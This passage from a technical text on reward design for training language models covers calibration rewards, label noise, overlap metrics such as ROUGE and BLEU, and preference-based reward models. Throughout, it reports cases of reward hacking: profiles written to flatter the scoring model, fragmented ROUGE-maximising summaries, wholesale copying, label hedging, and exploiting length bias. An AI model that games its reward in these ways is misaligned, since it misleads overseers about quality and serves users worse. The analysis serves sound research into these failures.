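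The correctness term is essential. With the squared error alone, a model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Even with the correctness term, not every measure that favours honest forecasts can replace the squared error. If correctness and a logarithmic score have equal weight, a model that states its confidence truthfully earns p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that its answer is right. This is 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and −0.19 for one with an even chance of being right. The model therefore does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer unless it has one that is at least about 65% likely to be right. Damani and colleagues attribute the problem to the logarithmic penalty having no upper limit.

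The researchers tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. In the training data, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last two columns average the results on six other datasets.

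| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Exact match | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Exact match and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that is right 63% of the time and always states full confidence would have a calibration error of 0.37, so the exact-match model had apparently learned to state almost full confidence every time. Asking it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced the error only to 0.34. The new reward reduced it far more, but the error on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

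The probability that the model assigns to its label token is a poor substitute for stated confidence if the model reasons first. The reasoning has usually determined the label before the model writes it, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues found that this made it hard to set a threshold for moderation. They averaged the label probability over several independently sampled chains of reasoning, which raised recall at 90% precision by about 0.05, with little further gain beyond four samples.

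### Format rewards and unrewarded reasoning

The program that checks the answer must first find it in the model's output. A *format reward*, like the one DeepSeek-AI gave for using the prescribed tags, helps early in training, when the model may put a correct label in the wrong place and get no reward for it.

Zeng and colleagues gave 1 point for the format and 1 for the correct label. A policy that follows the format and guesses at random among five labels earns 1.2 points out of 2 on average, so the total reward can rise to that level before the model learns anything about the task. When every sample in a group has the wrong label, GRPO can learn only from differences in format. It is safer to reward a correct label only when the format is valid, and to plot accuracy separately.

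The rule for matching labels also has to prevent a model from hedging by giving many labels. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) trained a model to describe emotions in its own words instead of choosing from a list. The scoring rule ignored synonyms, so extra words did not lower the score and could only improve the chance of a match. The model learned to write long lists of emotions, so the researchers added a penalty for the number of labels.

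Exact match also does not reward the reasoning. In Meta's moderation tasks, the explanations shrank during training from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and often contained almost nothing before the verdict. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but whether the term applies depends on the target. If nobody reads the explanation and the labels are just as accurate, a short one saves computing time. However, they also found that accuracy soon stopped improving, and that the model increasingly wrote justifications to fit the label. The number of factual errors fell, but mainly because shorter explanations contain fewer claims.

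They then added a reward for reaching a target length and another for the quality of the reasoning, scored by a language model or people. With both, F1 on one task rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another. The test set was small enough that the confidence intervals overlap (0.41 to 0.58 and 0.51 to 0.71 for the first model). For the first model, the length reward alone made no difference.

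### Errors in the labels

If a known label is wrong, the model earns its reward for repeating the mistake. Random mistakes do limited damage. If annotators mislabel 10% of two-class examples at random, the correct label still earns 0.9 on average and the wrong one 0.1, so the best general rule is unchanged. A training reward well above 0.9 would then suggest that the model is memorising individual errors. Systematic mistakes are worse. If annotators regularly mark sarcastic praise as positive, the policy will learn to do the same, and a test set from the same annotators will count this as correct. (Noise in the comparisons that train a reward model raises other problems, which a later section covers.)

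GRPO happens to give some protection against isolated labelling errors. If the model confidently gives the right answer to a mislabelled text, every sample earns 0 and the text has no effect on training, whereas supervised training makes its largest updates on such examples. But if one of 16 samples matches the wrong label, that sample has an advantage of 3.87, and training strongly reinforces it.

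Liu and colleagues looked for troublesome examples by sampling six answers to each of 677 training texts before training. All six answers were wrong on 76 texts, and they suspected that these texts supplied noisy rewards. They write that removing them consistently improved performance, but in their results F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.86. Training on only the 61 texts where the six answers disagreed gave 0.88. This makes sense, since those texts are the most likely to produce unequal rewards within a group, but it does not show whether the other labels were wrong.

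### Text rewarded by a downstream prediction

A model that writes free text can also be rewarded for correct labels, if another model predicts the labels from that text. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of this method at LinkedIn. A small language model read about 5,000 tokens on a member's career and job searches and wrote a short profile. A larger, frozen model then used the profile to predict how the member would respond to new job postings. The correct answers came from the site's logs, so nobody had to label data or write example profiles.

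The researchers compared three rewards:

| Reward | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Pointwise | 1 if the larger model correctly predicts whether the member applied for one job, otherwise 0 |
| Log-probability | The log odds that the larger model gives to the true outcome, limited to the range −4 to 6 |
| Listwise | How well the larger model ranks five jobs by the member's interest, with more weight on lists where the member's responses varied |

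Because the policy was writing free text again, it could again game the reward. Without a length limit, the profiles grew rapidly, because a longer text was more likely to contain something that helped the prediction. A penalty that increased with the square of the excess over 150 tokens kept the profiles near that length. The policy also added lists of jobs that the member might like, always in a new paragraph, so the researchers gave any profile with several paragraphs a reward of −1.

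The log-probability reward was the easiest to game. One profile written under it describes the member as "highly relevant to any job description" in several fields and calls the relevance score "extremely high". These claims are aimed at the scoring model and tell a reader little about the person. When a language model judged the profiles, those from the log-probability reward scored 84.7% for accuracy and 75% for conciseness, compared with 89.5% and 94% for the pointwise reward and 89% and 96% for the listwise reward.

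Arora and colleagues explain that the policy concentrates on whatever makes the prediction more certain and drops subtler information. As in the sentiment task, the log-odds reward keeps rising with certainty, whereas the pointwise reward stops rising once the answer is correct. The uneven limits may have made this worse. Half of the training examples were applications, so a profile that always pushed the log odds of applying to 6 would receive a reward of 6 half of the time and −4 the other half, an average of 1. A profile that left the larger model undecided would average 0.

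The team also fed the profiles into LinkedIn's click predictor and measured how well it ranked clicked jobs above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.743 with the existing hand-made features, 0.749 with listwise profiles and 0.769 with pointwise ones. The predictor also scores one job at a time, which may favour the pointwise profiles. In a two-week trial on the live site, job applications were 1.2% higher than with the existing features.

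## Summaries scored by overlap with a reference

LinkedIn could reward its profiles by a prediction because its logs recorded what members did next. A summary of a news story usually has no later event to check it against. Many datasets do include a summary of each document by a human writer, known as the *reference*, and for years the usual reward counted how much wording a generated summary shared with it. (This reference is a text, and has nothing to do with the reference model in the KL penalty.)

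### How ROUGE and BLEU count

ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, is a family of such counts. ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of neighbouring words. Let c be the number of words (or pairs) in the generated summary, r the number in the reference, and M the number they share. The precision, recall and F1 used for labels then become

precision = M/c,  recall = M/r,  F1 = 2M/(c + r)

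ROUGE-L uses the same formulas, but M is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Longer summaries tend to score higher on recall and lower on precision, so most researchers report F1.

Suppose the reference is "the plane is grounded in China by bad weather". One summary rewords it correctly, and another changes a single word and makes it false:

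| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad weather grounded the plane in China | 0.875 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| the plane is grounded in China by bad pilots | 0.889 | 0.875 | 0.889 |

All seven words of the true summary occur in the nine-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 14/16. But the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both is "the plane in China", so its ROUGE-L is only 8/16. The false summary matches eight words out of nine, all in order, so it gets 16/18 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. It scores higher than the true summary on all three measures.

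BLEU, which comes from machine translation, penalises rewording more heavily. It multiplies the precisions for sequences of one, two, three and four words, takes the fourth root, and reduces the result if the text is shorter than the reference. The false summary's precisions are 8/9, 7/8, 6/7 and 5/6, so its BLEU is 0.86. The true summary shares no sequence of three words with the reference, so its BLEU is 0 unless the program smooths the counts.

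*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) describes the same weakness, noting that a correct summary can lose points for using synonyms. Overlap works better as a rough measure of a whole system than the example suggests, because few systems copy a reference and then change the one word that matters. It is more likely to fail as a training reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

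### Why researchers trained on the test metric

Supervised training teaches a model to predict each word of the reference from the reference's earlier words. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) pointed out two mismatches between this training and testing. During a test the model continues from its own words, including its mistakes, which it never did in training. They called this *exposure bias*. The training loss also scores one word at a time, whereas the test measures overlap over the whole text. Overlap can't be differentiated, but a policy gradient can still use it as a reward because it needs only the reward's value. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which describes a faster way to compute BLEU during training, credits Ranzato and colleagues with bringing this kind of training to language tasks.

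Their summarisation task was to write a headline, about ten words long, from the first sentence of a news article. Reinforcement learning from a random starting policy never got anywhere, because the vocabulary contained thousands of words and almost every random headline was worthless. They therefore began with supervised training, then switched the last two or three words of each headline to reinforcement learning, and moved the boundary back in steps until the reward governed the whole headline. ROUGE-2 rose from 13.01 to 16.22. (Papers usually multiply these scores by 100.)

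The researchers also tested each model on the metric it had not trained on. Supervised training gave a BLEU of 8.16. Training on BLEU raised it to 9.32, but training on ROUGE-2 lowered it to 5.80. Their ROUGE-2 measured only recall, so the model probably gained from extra words that BLEU penalises. Ranzato and colleagues concluded that it is important to train on the metric used in the test. Another reading is that at least one of the metrics had stopped tracking headline quality, since the two moved in opposite directions.

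*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared the overlap metrics BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE as rewards for answering questions about speech. Each reward gave the best result on its own metric, usually at the expense of the others. BLEU gave the best average, but that average covered only text-comparison metrics.

### The highest ROUGE and the least readable text

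Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) moved from headlines to multi-sentence summaries in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* and asked people to rate the results. They used the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which pairs news articles with short human-written highlights.

Their update is called *self-critical* because the model's own most likely output serves as the baseline. For each article x, the model writes one summary ŷ by always taking the most probable next word, and another, yˢ, by sampling. Training then lowers

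L_rl = [ r(ŷ) − r(yˢ) ] · Σ log p(yˢ_t | yˢ_1, …, yˢ_{t−1}, x)

where r is ROUGE-L. If the sampled summary scores 0.43 and the baseline 0.38, the bracket is −0.05, and lowering the loss makes the sampled summary more probable. The method needs no value network, only a second summary per article.

Paulus and colleagues warned that a model could raise ROUGE without becoming more readable or relevant, so they also tried a mixed loss:

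L_mixed = γ · L_rl + (1 − γ) · L_ml

L_ml is the supervised loss on the reference, and γ was 0.9984, so the supervised part has a weight of only 0.0016. But the two parts differ in scale. In the example above, the sampled summary's log probability would have a weight of about 0.05. The supervised part also raises the probability of human-written text at every step, while the reward part makes some samples more likely and others less likely. The supervised part therefore restrains the policy in much the same way as a KL penalty.

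Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10. (Readability here means how well written a summary is, and relevance how well it captures the important parts of the article.)

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
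| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but raters scored it lowest on both of their criteria. Its summary of an article about the Bahrain Grand Prix begins sensibly and then breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It also has Jenson Button, who did not start the race, finishing ahead of another driver. This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary.

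The F1 threshold from classification explains why such fragments score well. Adding a word raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is greater than half the current F1. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, any word with more than about a 20% chance of extending the match is worth adding, whether or not it completes a sentence. Once the model has included the obvious content, common words such as "in" and "the" are likely to exceed this threshold.

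The same rule fits another of their observations. When they used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. ROUGE-2 scores on this dataset are around 0.16, so another pair of words needs only about an 8% chance of matching to raise the score.

The mixed model kept about two fifths of the gain in ROUGE-L and got the best ratings, although its lead over the supervised model was small. Overlap therefore worked as a reward when a second term kept the text fluent. On New York Times articles, adding the supervised term lowered ROUGE-L only slightly, from 43.27 to 43.10, so a team that looked only at ROUGE would have had no reason to include it.

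### Rewards for saliency and entailment

ROUGE gives every word the same weight, so "by" counts as much as "weather". Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) tried to correct this in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* with a network that estimates how important each word is. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and treated the words that answered a question as important. They then used the network's probabilities as weights when calculating ROUGE.

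In the plane example, suppose that "plane", "grounded", "China", "bad", "weather" and "pilots" have a weight of 1 and the other words 0. The true summary's ROUGE-1 rises to 1 and the false one's falls to 0.8, so the true summary now scores higher. The false summary still has the higher ROUGE-L, 0.8 against 0.4, because the weights don't correct for differences in word order. Pasunuru and Bansal based their rewards on ROUGE-L.

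Their second reward addresses the false statement directly. An *entailment classifier* estimates whether one text follows logically from another. They used it to check each sentence of the summary against the reference and averaged the probabilities. "Bad weather grounded the plane in China" follows from the reference, and the version with pilots does not. They used the reference because checking against the whole article worked less well, probably because the classifier had never seen such long texts in training. (Later checkers can use the source itself, as a later section explains.)

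Very short sentences got misleadingly high entailment scores, so the researchers multiplied the average score by the ratio of the summary's length to the reference's. This correction, as written, has no upper limit, so a model could double its reward by writing a single entailed sentence twice. The runs also included a supervised loss, which would discourage this.

Pasunuru and Bansal alternated between a saliency reward and an entailment reward from one batch to the next, so they did not have to choose weights for combining them. ROUGE-L was 36.07 after supervised training, 36.66 with plain ROUGE-L as the reward and 37.10 with the two alternating rewards. The difference was larger on a second news dataset that the models had not trained on, where the three scores were 32.19, 32.72 and 35.52. The entailment reward raised the average entailment score only from 27.21% to 28.98%, compared with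 28.23% for plain ROUGE-L.

People compared summaries of 100 articles and judged the combined model's more relevant in 55 cases and an earlier supervised model's more relevant in 34. They also found the combined model's summaries more readable, by 54 to 33. But the judges didn't compare the combined model with the one trained on plain ROUGE, so their judgements don't show that the two new terms helped.

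### Rewards from answering questions

*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that a good summary should let a reader answer questions about the article. Their program hides a named entity, such as a person or a place, in a sentence from the article. A question-answering model then tries to fill the gap using only the summary. One score measures how much its answer overlaps with the hidden words, and another is the probability it gives to the correct answer. Neither score needs a reference summary.

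Hiding only named entities limits which errors the questions can detect. If the plane sentence came from an article, the only gap would be "China", which both summaries include. The question would not test whether a summary blamed the weather or the pilots.

The researchers tested the question-answering scores against the human ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of 0.18 with relevance and 0.13 with readability, compared with 0.31 and 0.33 for the probability score. The comparison probably favours the probability score, because a third of the rated summaries came from the model trained on ROUGE-L, which had learned to score well on ROUGE while writing badly. No model had yet been trained on the question-answering scores.

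They then used both scores together with ROUGE-L as a reward, either with equal weights or with weights fitted to half of those human ratings. Three people rated summaries of 50 articles:

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and questions, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| ROUGE-L and questions, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
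| Fitted weights, plus test articles without their summaries | 37.96 | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human-written references | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The second row shows the same effect that Paulus and colleagues found, but in a more extreme form. The question-answering rewards did raise relevance. They raised it most when the model was also trained on the articles it would later summarise, which is possible only with a reward that needs no reference summary.

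The good readability is harder to credit to the reward, because a lower γ gives the supervised loss more weight. Scialom and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which gives that loss about 300 times the weight that Paulus and colleagues gave it. That would keep summaries readable with almost any reward. They nevertheless took the setting as a sign that their reward did not need the supervised loss for this.

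*SUMONE* (2026) uses a similar approach to train a model to summarise an AI agent's past activity. It hides blocks of the history, has a frozen model reconstruct them from the summary, and uses a language model to judge how much of the reconstruction is correct and how much of the original it recovers. It also subtracts a penalty for length, because without the penalty, the reward could favour a summary that keeps most of the history. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) likewise combines an F1 score with a length reward, but calculates the F1 on topics instead of words.

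### When the model writes better than the reference

Overlap also becomes less informative as models improve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) evaluated summaries of Reddit posts, using the posters' own short summaries as references. When both summaries in a pair came from supervised models, labellers preferred the one with the higher ROUGE about 57% of the time. For pairs from models trained on human feedback, this fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

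The references are a likely cause. Labellers preferred one feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit writers' own 61% of the time. Once a model writes better than the reference, resembling the reference is no longer a sign of quality. The labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a CNN/Daily Mail article to its reference summary.

Stiennon and colleagues also used ROUGE to choose the best of n sampled summaries. As n grew, summary quality, as judged by labellers, peaked early and at a lower level than with a reward model trained on human choices. This procedure did not change the model's parameters, so the decline came from selecting more strongly on ROUGE, not from unstable training.

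### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

By 2025, powerful language models could supply better references than a small model could write, and this changed the results. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses, and collected reference responses from stronger models. They then measured how often users had preferred the response with the higher BLEU score. With five references per request, BLEU matched the user's preference 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% and 77.6% for two reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer response.

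They then trained small models with GRPO, using BLEU as the reward. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, averaged over four benchmarks on which another language model judged the responses:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 |
| Supervised, one pass over the data | 40.0 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 |

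Two annotators compared 120 pairs of responses and judged the BLEU-trained model better than or tied with the one trained on the reward model in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. Both co-wrote the paper, although they hadn't seen any outputs beforehand.

The BLEU-trained model was also somewhat more accurate on questions about facts. On history questions it scored 54.2 for factuality, compared with 50.5 for the model trained on the reward model. This is consistent with the plane example, because models don't usually make mistakes that change one word of a perfect reference. When one response gives the world's population in 2000 as 6.1 billion and another as 6.955 billion, BLEU will tend to score the first higher if the reference has the right figure. BLEU also penalises the fragments of 2017, because a stray "in" may match as a single word but breaks the longer matches around it.

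The result depends on several conditions, including the choice of prompts. When Chang and colleagues trained on the 1,000 prompts where the untrained model's BLEU was lowest, the average was 45.3. With 1,000 random prompts it was 40.7, and with the 1,000 easiest it was 33.4, slightly worse than no training.

The choice of references also matters. Training with references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an average score of 42.4, while references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model by the ranking the researchers cite, gave only 34.6. Length may explain the gap, because Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens and the policy was limited to 512 during training, so it could not match a reference of average length. BLEU also agreed poorly with users' judgements on mathematics and reasoning, where the same answer can be written in many ways.

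Other recent results are more mixed. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) trained models to explain their answers and used three language models as judges. The judges preferred explanations from training with a ROUGE reward to the baseline's by 40 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons. A reward for similarity in meaning did better by another 47 points, and adding ROUGE to it made the result slightly worse. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) rewards a sample for agreeing with the other samples, so it needs no references in training. On news summaries, this raised a Llama model's ROUGE-L from 0.361 to 0.419. The gain was much smaller with a Mistral model, and according to the paper, some training on references over-optimised a substitute metric without improving ROUGE-L.

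Overlap scores are fast to compute. Chang and colleagues measured 0.0008 seconds per response for a fast BLEU program and 0.0393 for the smaller reward model. But anyone who can calculate BLEU already has references, and can use them for supervised training. With equal numbers of steps, supervised training did slightly better than reinforcement learning with BLEU on the 7-billion-parameter model and clearly better on the 3-billion one (37.7 compared with 33.8), while the two were about even on a Llama model. A team with good references should probably try supervised training first, and treat BLEU as a faster alternative to a reward model for any reinforcement learning that follows.

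## Summaries scored by a model of human preference

A reader can tell which of two summaries is better without a reference summary, but training needs scores for a large number of texts. Ziegler and colleagues scored two million texts in each training run but collected at most 60,000 human judgements. They trained a reward model on those judgements and used it to score everything the policy wrote.

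### From comparisons to a reward

Stiennon and colleagues describe the method as a cycle of three steps:

1. Sample pairs of summaries of the same post, from the current policy and other sources, and ask labellers which is better.
2. Train a reward model to predict the labellers' choices.
3. Train the policy with PPO to raise the reward model's score, minus a KL penalty. Then start again with the new policy's summaries.

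The second step assumes that choices depend on the difference between two scores. If y₁ and y₀ are summaries of the same post x, a labeller picks y₁ with probability

σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

When a labeller has preferred y₁, training lowers

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) )

Suppose the reward model at first gives 0.4 to the true summary of the plane story, which blames bad weather, and 1.0 to the false one, which blames bad pilots. The difference is −0.6, so the predicted chance that a labeller picks the true summary is 35%. A labeller does pick it, and the loss is −log 0.354, or 1.04. The update raises the true summary's score and lowers the other's, both in proportion to a factor of 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. Once the scores reach 1.2 and 0.2, the predicted chance is 73%, the loss is 0.31 and the factor is 0.27.

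If labellers disagree, the average loss is lowest at a finite difference between the two summaries' scores. When 73% of them prefer the true summary, that difference is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, in its favour. The reward is therefore in log odds, like the sentiment classifier's. Its zero point is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every summary's score leaves the loss unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries had an average score of 0.

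Random labelling mistakes shrink the differences in score. If careful labellers would pick the true summary 95% of the time, the best-fitting difference is 2.9. If they also click the wrong button in a tenth of cases, the rate falls to 86% and the difference to 1.8. The true summary still scores higher, and the smaller difference affects training much as a larger β would. As in classification, mistakes that many labellers share do more harm.

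Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to choose the best of four summaries, to get more information from each post they read. The loss is the negative logarithm of the ratio of e^r for the chosen summary to the sum of e^r over all four. With two summaries, this is the pairwise loss. The team had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the policy's output changed.

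### A policy that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues ran their summarisation experiments on Reddit posts and CNN/Daily Mail articles. A reward model trained only on the untrained model's summaries may score the policy's later summaries inaccurately, so the team kept collecting labels during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Labellers preferred the resulting policy in 64% of cases on Reddit and 65% on news when comparing it with one trained using only labels for the untrained model's summaries.

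The policy trained on 60,000 labels mostly copied. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers liked the results:

| Compared with | Policy preferred, Reddit | Policy preferred, news |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model, then trained on human choices | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written references | 96% | 84% |
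| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The last row is awkward because copying three sentences requires no training. The policy did vary what it copied. Its summaries began with the source's first three words in 28% of all Reddit cases, but in only 0.2% of cases where the post opened with a greeting or a filler such as "ok". The untrained model also skipped such openings, so the reward may not be the cause.

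One of the paper's two explanations for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise information that was not in the source, and did not mention copying. The untrained model sometimes copied, those summaries were accurate, and training reinforced them. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model had 26 accurate ones on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. The model with both kinds of training, which copied whole sentences only 6% and 30% of the time, had 11 and 20.

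Accuracy can explain why labellers preferred the copying policy to other models, which often swapped names or merged sentences into false ones. It does not explain well why they preferred it to human-written summaries, so the paper suggests that labellers also used copying as a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than judging whether a paraphrase is faithful, and the team did not notice the habit. Because labels went into training continuously, a careless labeller's choices could reach the reward model before anyone checked them.

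The agreement rates give this some support. On Reddit, two labellers picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time, compared with 38% for a labeller and a researcher and 61% for two researchers. A habit that labellers shared and researchers lacked would produce this pattern. But the difference is small, and the paper's main text gives the rate between researchers and labellers as 46%, not 38%.

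Later evidence suggests that the shortcut matters more for the Reddit result than for the news result. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 news articles for which their own, better-trained labellers had rated the first three sentences far above the reference. Thirteen of the references left out a key point, often because the writer had assumed that readers would see the headline, and 10 contained information that was not in the article. Careful labellers could reasonably reject such references. On Reddit, the labellers in the 2019 experiment preferred a post's first three sentences to the poster's own summary 97% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues found that copying did poorly with their labellers. The two teams filtered the posts differently, but the reversal suggests that the earlier Reddit result was due more to the labellers than to the references.

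### Better labels and a better policy

Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, designed their procedure to address these problems. They collected labels in large batches between training runs, which left time to check them. Labellers earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed, so they had less reason to rush. Their paid training showed them the researchers' choices and the reasons for them, and they could ask questions in a shared chat room.

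Before reading a post, labellers also wrote down what they thought each summary meant. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. The instructions listed six criteria in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity and matching the post's style.

On pairs of summaries from one supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which were for four options, because chance agreement with two options is 50%. Across the whole training set, the team estimated that labellers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

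The new policies had 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and trained on about 65,000 comparisons. The smaller one beat the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger policy beat them about 70% of the time. In a separate evaluation, labellers gave 45% of the larger policy's summaries the top score of 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% for the supervised model and 23% for the posters' summaries. The policy's summaries improved most in how much of the important information they covered.

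Heavy copying did not return: 46% of the word pairs in the larger policy's summaries also appeared in the post in the same order, slightly less than the supervised model's 49%. The labels may not fully explain this, because these policies started from a supervised model, and the 2019 model that started from one also copied little.

The comparison with supervised training is also limited, because the supervised models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues point out that, for a fair test, labellers would have needed to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries to imitate, which the team could not afford. The preference-based method took thousands of hours of labelling, and the reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days.

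The reward model was sensitive to meaning in ways that ROUGE is not. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time. The smaller reward model usually gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added at the end, even on a forum for embarrassing stories where nobody was asking for advice. About two thirds of the training posts were about relationships, and many of those asked for advice, which may explain the higher scores.

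Training can find such weaknesses if it goes on long enough. The team trained several policies on an earlier reward model, using a different β for each, and had labellers compare the results with the references. Light training improved the summaries. With more, the predicted preference kept rising while the real one fell, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The final policies had diverged from the supervised model by only 14 and 18 nats. The paper also prints samples from a policy at about 250 nats, which its researchers call long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still give the rough gist of the post. (A later section covers what determines the turning point.)

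### Length bias

Labellers often prefer the longer of two summaries, sometimes with good reason, since it can cover more. On news summaries from a supervised model, picking the longer one matched the labellers' choice 62.4% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the larger reward model, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

The policies learned to write close to the limit of 48 tokens. To estimate how much this helped them, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice between summaries from which models had written them and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero, as if both summaries were equally long, lowered the larger policy's win rate against the references by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length explained about a third of that policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

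That correction applies to the evaluation and does not change the reward. The reward model's bias toward longer summaries showed up when labellers edited summaries to improve them. If the edit made a summary shorter, other labellers preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) If the edit made it longer, both rates were about 89%. The reward model had therefore learned an exaggerated version of the labellers' real preference for longer summaries.

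A small bias in the reward model can have a large effect after training. Suppose the model adds 0.015 for every extra token, regardless of content. A summary ten tokens longer gains 0.15, which raises its predicted chance of being preferred only from 50% to 54%. But at β = 0.05, the value in the main runs, the optimal policy multiplies the longer summary's relative probability by e^(0.15/0.05), or about 20. The strict token limit kept summaries from growing much longer.

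General assistants rarely have a length limit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a result by Singhal and colleagues (2023), in which a policy trained on a reward model based on votes from the Stack Exchange question sites produced long answers of lower quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward gaming. It adds that DPO produces similar shortcuts, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem.

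The obvious way to correct a bias towards length is to subtract a length penalty from the score. *CoLD* (2025) does this for reward models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution, and adds a small network that estimates how much of a score comes from wordy phrasing. The fixed penalty is meant for extremely long steps, where the network's estimates may be unreliable.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a length correction on five reward models, which had to score a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. The correct solution was either concise or rewritten to be at least two to three times as long. These are the success rates before and after the correction, in per cent:

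| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Long, before | Long, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest design in the table, succeeded only when the correct solution was long. After the correction it did slightly worse than chance on both versions, so its earlier success apparently came almost entirely from length. The other four reward models failed more often when the correct solution was long. The correction helped them and barely hurt their results on concise solutions. Deducting points for length without first measuring the direction of the bias could make a reward model like these four worse.

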